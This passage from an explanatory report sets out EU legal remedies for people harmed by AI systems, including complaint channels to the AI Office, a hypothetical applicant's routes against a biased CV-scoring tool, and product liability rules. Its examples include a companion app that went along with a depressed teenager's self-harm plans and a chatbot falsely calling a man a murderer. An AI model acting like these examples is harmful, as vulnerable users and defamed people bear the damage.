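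This answers only part of the criticism. A company answering a formal question still gives its own account, though it can be fined for misleading answers. An independent evaluation would be better evidence, but the Commission has not announced one. With 36 or 38 people, it could not test every advanced model in depth. A company's claims about discrimination can be fairly easy to check, however, because anyone with access to a model can repeat the name-swapping and dialect tests described earlier.

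### Who may complain to the AI Office

The AI Office has three channels for reports, and the choice depends on who is reporting and about what:

| Channel | Who may use it | What they may report | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint tool | Anyone | Systems that the AI Office supervises | No |
| Downstream channel | Companies that build systems on someone else's model | Breaches of model providers' duties | No |
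| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to a provider | Breaches concerning models, or systems that the AI Office supervises | Yes |

According to the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool*, the general tool does not accept complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which set out the duties of model providers. A woman who believes that the Californian company never checked its training data for bias therefore has no formal channel for that complaint. The firm in Lyon has one, but it would have to complain about its own supplier under its own name. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that the supplier can get access to the file to defend itself, and that the Commission keeps the complainant's data for ten years after closing the case. A small firm that depends on one supplier will probably hesitate to use this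 channel.

Employees may be the better source, since they can know what a company found in its training data and chose not to document. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) reports that the Commission opened the tool in November 2025 and that contractors, shareholders and board members can also use it. Legal protection against employer retaliation began only in August 2026, as Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* had warned.

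### What a rejected applicant can do

Suppose the bank in Frankfurt rejects Ayşe Yılmaz because the Lyon firm's tool gave her CV a low score. She suspects that her name was the reason. She can try several routes, and she does not have to choose just one:

| Route | What she must show | What it can lead to | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market surveillance authority | Grounds to suspect a breach of the AI Act | Correction or withdrawal of the tool, a fine | No |
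| Equality body | Grounds to suspect discrimination | Advice, an inquiry, an opinion or decision, support in court | In some countries |
| Data protection authority | Grounds to suspect misuse of her personal data | Access to her data, a ban on the processing, a fine | No |
| Court, under equality law | Facts that suggest discrimination | A judgment against the bank | Yes |
| Court, under the GDPR | A breach, actual damage and a link between them | A judgment against the bank, or another company responsible for the data | Yes |

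**Finding out what happened.** Yılmaz should probably begin with the GDPR, because it lets her ask the bank for the data it holds about her, and the bank must normally reply within a month. If the decision was automated, she can also ask how it was made. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it, and the same reasoning could apply to a CV score. In 2025 the Court added that the explanation must be intelligible, so a company cannot simply send a formula. This right to an explanation may not apply if a recruiter at the bank really reconsidered every application.

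Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation from the deployer when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that seriously affects someone, even if the decision is not fully automated. But the rules that define high-risk systems apply only from December 2027, so the bank could argue that Yılmaz cannot use this right yet.

**The market surveillance authority.** A complaint under the AI Act would achieve little for her in 2026. The Article 10 duty to examine training data for bias does not apply to the tool yet, and Article 5 does not ban biased hiring software. From December 2027, unless the tool was old enough to be exempt, the authority could investigate whether the firm had complied with Article 10, order it to correct the tool or take it off the market, and fine it. The authority must take her complaint into account, but the Act does not entitle her to a decision on it.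 If the Californian company had made the hiring tool itself, she would complain to the AI Office instead.

Every member state must have at least one equality body, a public body that promotes equal treatment and helps victims of discrimination. Two directives from 2024, which member states had to implement by 19 June 2026, set minimum standards for these bodies. They must be able to investigate a case, give an opinion or a decision, and take part in court proceedings. Each country decides whether the decisions are binding. The main advantage for Yılmaz is free help from people who know what evidence a court will want.

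Article 77 of the AI Act should make that evidence easier to get. It lets authorities that protect fundamental rights, including equality bodies, obtain documents that companies must keep about high-risk systems. Since the 2026 amendments, an equality body has to request these documents from the market surveillance authority, which must respond without undue delay. The equality body keeps any power it has under other laws to ask the company directly. If the documents are not enough, it can ask the market surveillance authority to arrange a test of the system. However, until the high-risk duties apply, the firm in Lyon may not have produced the most useful documents.

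**The data protection authority** can examine whether the bank used Yılmaz's data lawfully and fairly, order it to stop, and fine it up to 4% of its worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher. In 2021 Italy's authority ordered the food delivery company Foodinho to prevent discriminatory use of customer ratings. It also fined the company €2.6 million over how its software managed riders, but the money went to the state rather than the riders.

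In court, Yılmaz's strongest claim for compensation is against the bank, under the national law that implements the race directive. Once she has shown facts that suggest discrimination, the bank must disprove it. In *Draehmpaehl*, a 1997 case on sex discrimination, the Court of Justice held that a state may not make compensation depend on the employer's fault. It also accepted a limit of three months' salary for applicants who would not have been hired even without discrimination. If the same limit applied to Yılmaz and the job paid €4,000 a month, she could receive at most €12,000, unless she would have been hired without the discrimination. That may not pay for a statistical analysis of the bank's hiring, which is another reason to involve the equality body.

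She could add a claim under the GDPR for financial loss or distress. The Court of Justice has held that the distress need not be serious, but that a claimant must prove the breach caused her actual damage.

People harmed by a model's text or images have different options. A man whom a chatbot falsely calls a murderer has a better case under data protection or defamation law than under the AI Act. A woman whose colleague used an app to make a fake nude image of her can report the app's provider under the new Article 5 ban, in addition to any criminal complaint against the colleague. The AI Office handles her complaint if the provider also developed the model; otherwise a national authority does. Consumer organisations can sue over breaches of the AI Act that harm many users, because the EU's directive on representative actions covers the Act.

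### The new Product Liability Directive

Product liability law makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by defective products, even if they were not careless. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) expressly includes software, whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still applies to older products, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether it covers software.

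An injured person can claim for three kinds of damage:

- Death or personal injury, including medically recognised harm to psychological health.
- Damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for professional purposes.
- Destruction or corruption of data that the person does not use for professional purposes.

The companion app described earlier went along with a depressed 15-year-old's plans to hurt himself. If he injured himself, or a doctor diagnosed a worsening of his illness, his family could sue the app's maker. They could also sue the company that supplied the language model if the model was defective, since manufacturers of defective components are liable too. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity.

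The family must prove that the app was defective, that the boy suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers the product's foreseeable use, the needs of its intended users, and any ability it has to keep learning after release.

The directive makes this easier to prove. If the family present enough evidence to make their claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its safety tests and the logs of the conversations, while protecting trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the app was defective. It must also presume this if the app broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm. If the case is so technically complex that the family still face excessive difficulties,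 they need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

The company's best defence may be that the harm came from information. According to the directive's recitals, information is not a product, and liability does not cover the content of digital files such as e-books. In 2021 the Court of Justice rejected a product liability claim over an Austrian newspaper's health column, which had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A chatbot's answer is also text, but the comparison with a newspaper is weak because the app's maker chose how the app responds to a child who mentions self-harm, and those choices are part of how the software works. Courts have not yet decided whether the defence applies to chatbots.

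Yılmaz could not use this directive. Losing the chance of a job is not one of the three kinds of damage it covers, and according to a recital, discrimination, privacy breaches and purely financial losses do not by themselves lead to liability. If the rejection had caused diagnosed depression, that damage would qualify, but she would still have to persuade a court that a biased CV-ranking tool was unsafe as product law defines it. Legislators wrote the directive for dangerous products and left discrimination to other laws, which mostly make the employer pay.

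### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the Commission had proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, alongside the revision of product liability. It gave discrimination in AI-assisted recruitment as an example of harm for which the directive would make it easier to get compensation. The proposal covered fault-based claims under national law and did not limit the kinds of damage.

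It would have helped Yılmaz to sue the firm in Lyon. First, a court could have ordered the firm to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. Second, if she proved that the firm had broken certain AI Act duties, including the rules on training data in Article 10, and that the breach had probably influenced the tool's output, the court would have presumed that it had. She would still have had to show that the output caused her loss.

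Without that presumption, she may have to prove that a flaw in 2,000 old hiring records lowered the score of one particular CV. Even an expert with full access to the model might be unable to prove this. National courts can relax their standards of proof, but they will do so differently in each country.

In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it did so later that year. Industry groups had argued that the AI Act and the revised product liability rules were enough. Axel Voss, who led Parliament's work on the proposal, opposed the withdrawal.

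The loss is smaller than it first appears, because equality law already lets Yılmaz sue the bank without proving fault. The directive would also have helped little before the high-risk duties applied. But it would have given the firm in Lyon, and perhaps its Californian supplier, a stronger financial reason to look for bias. Without it, the bank pays first and must try to recover the money under its contract with the firm. That contract may cap the firm's liability at what the bank paid for the tool.
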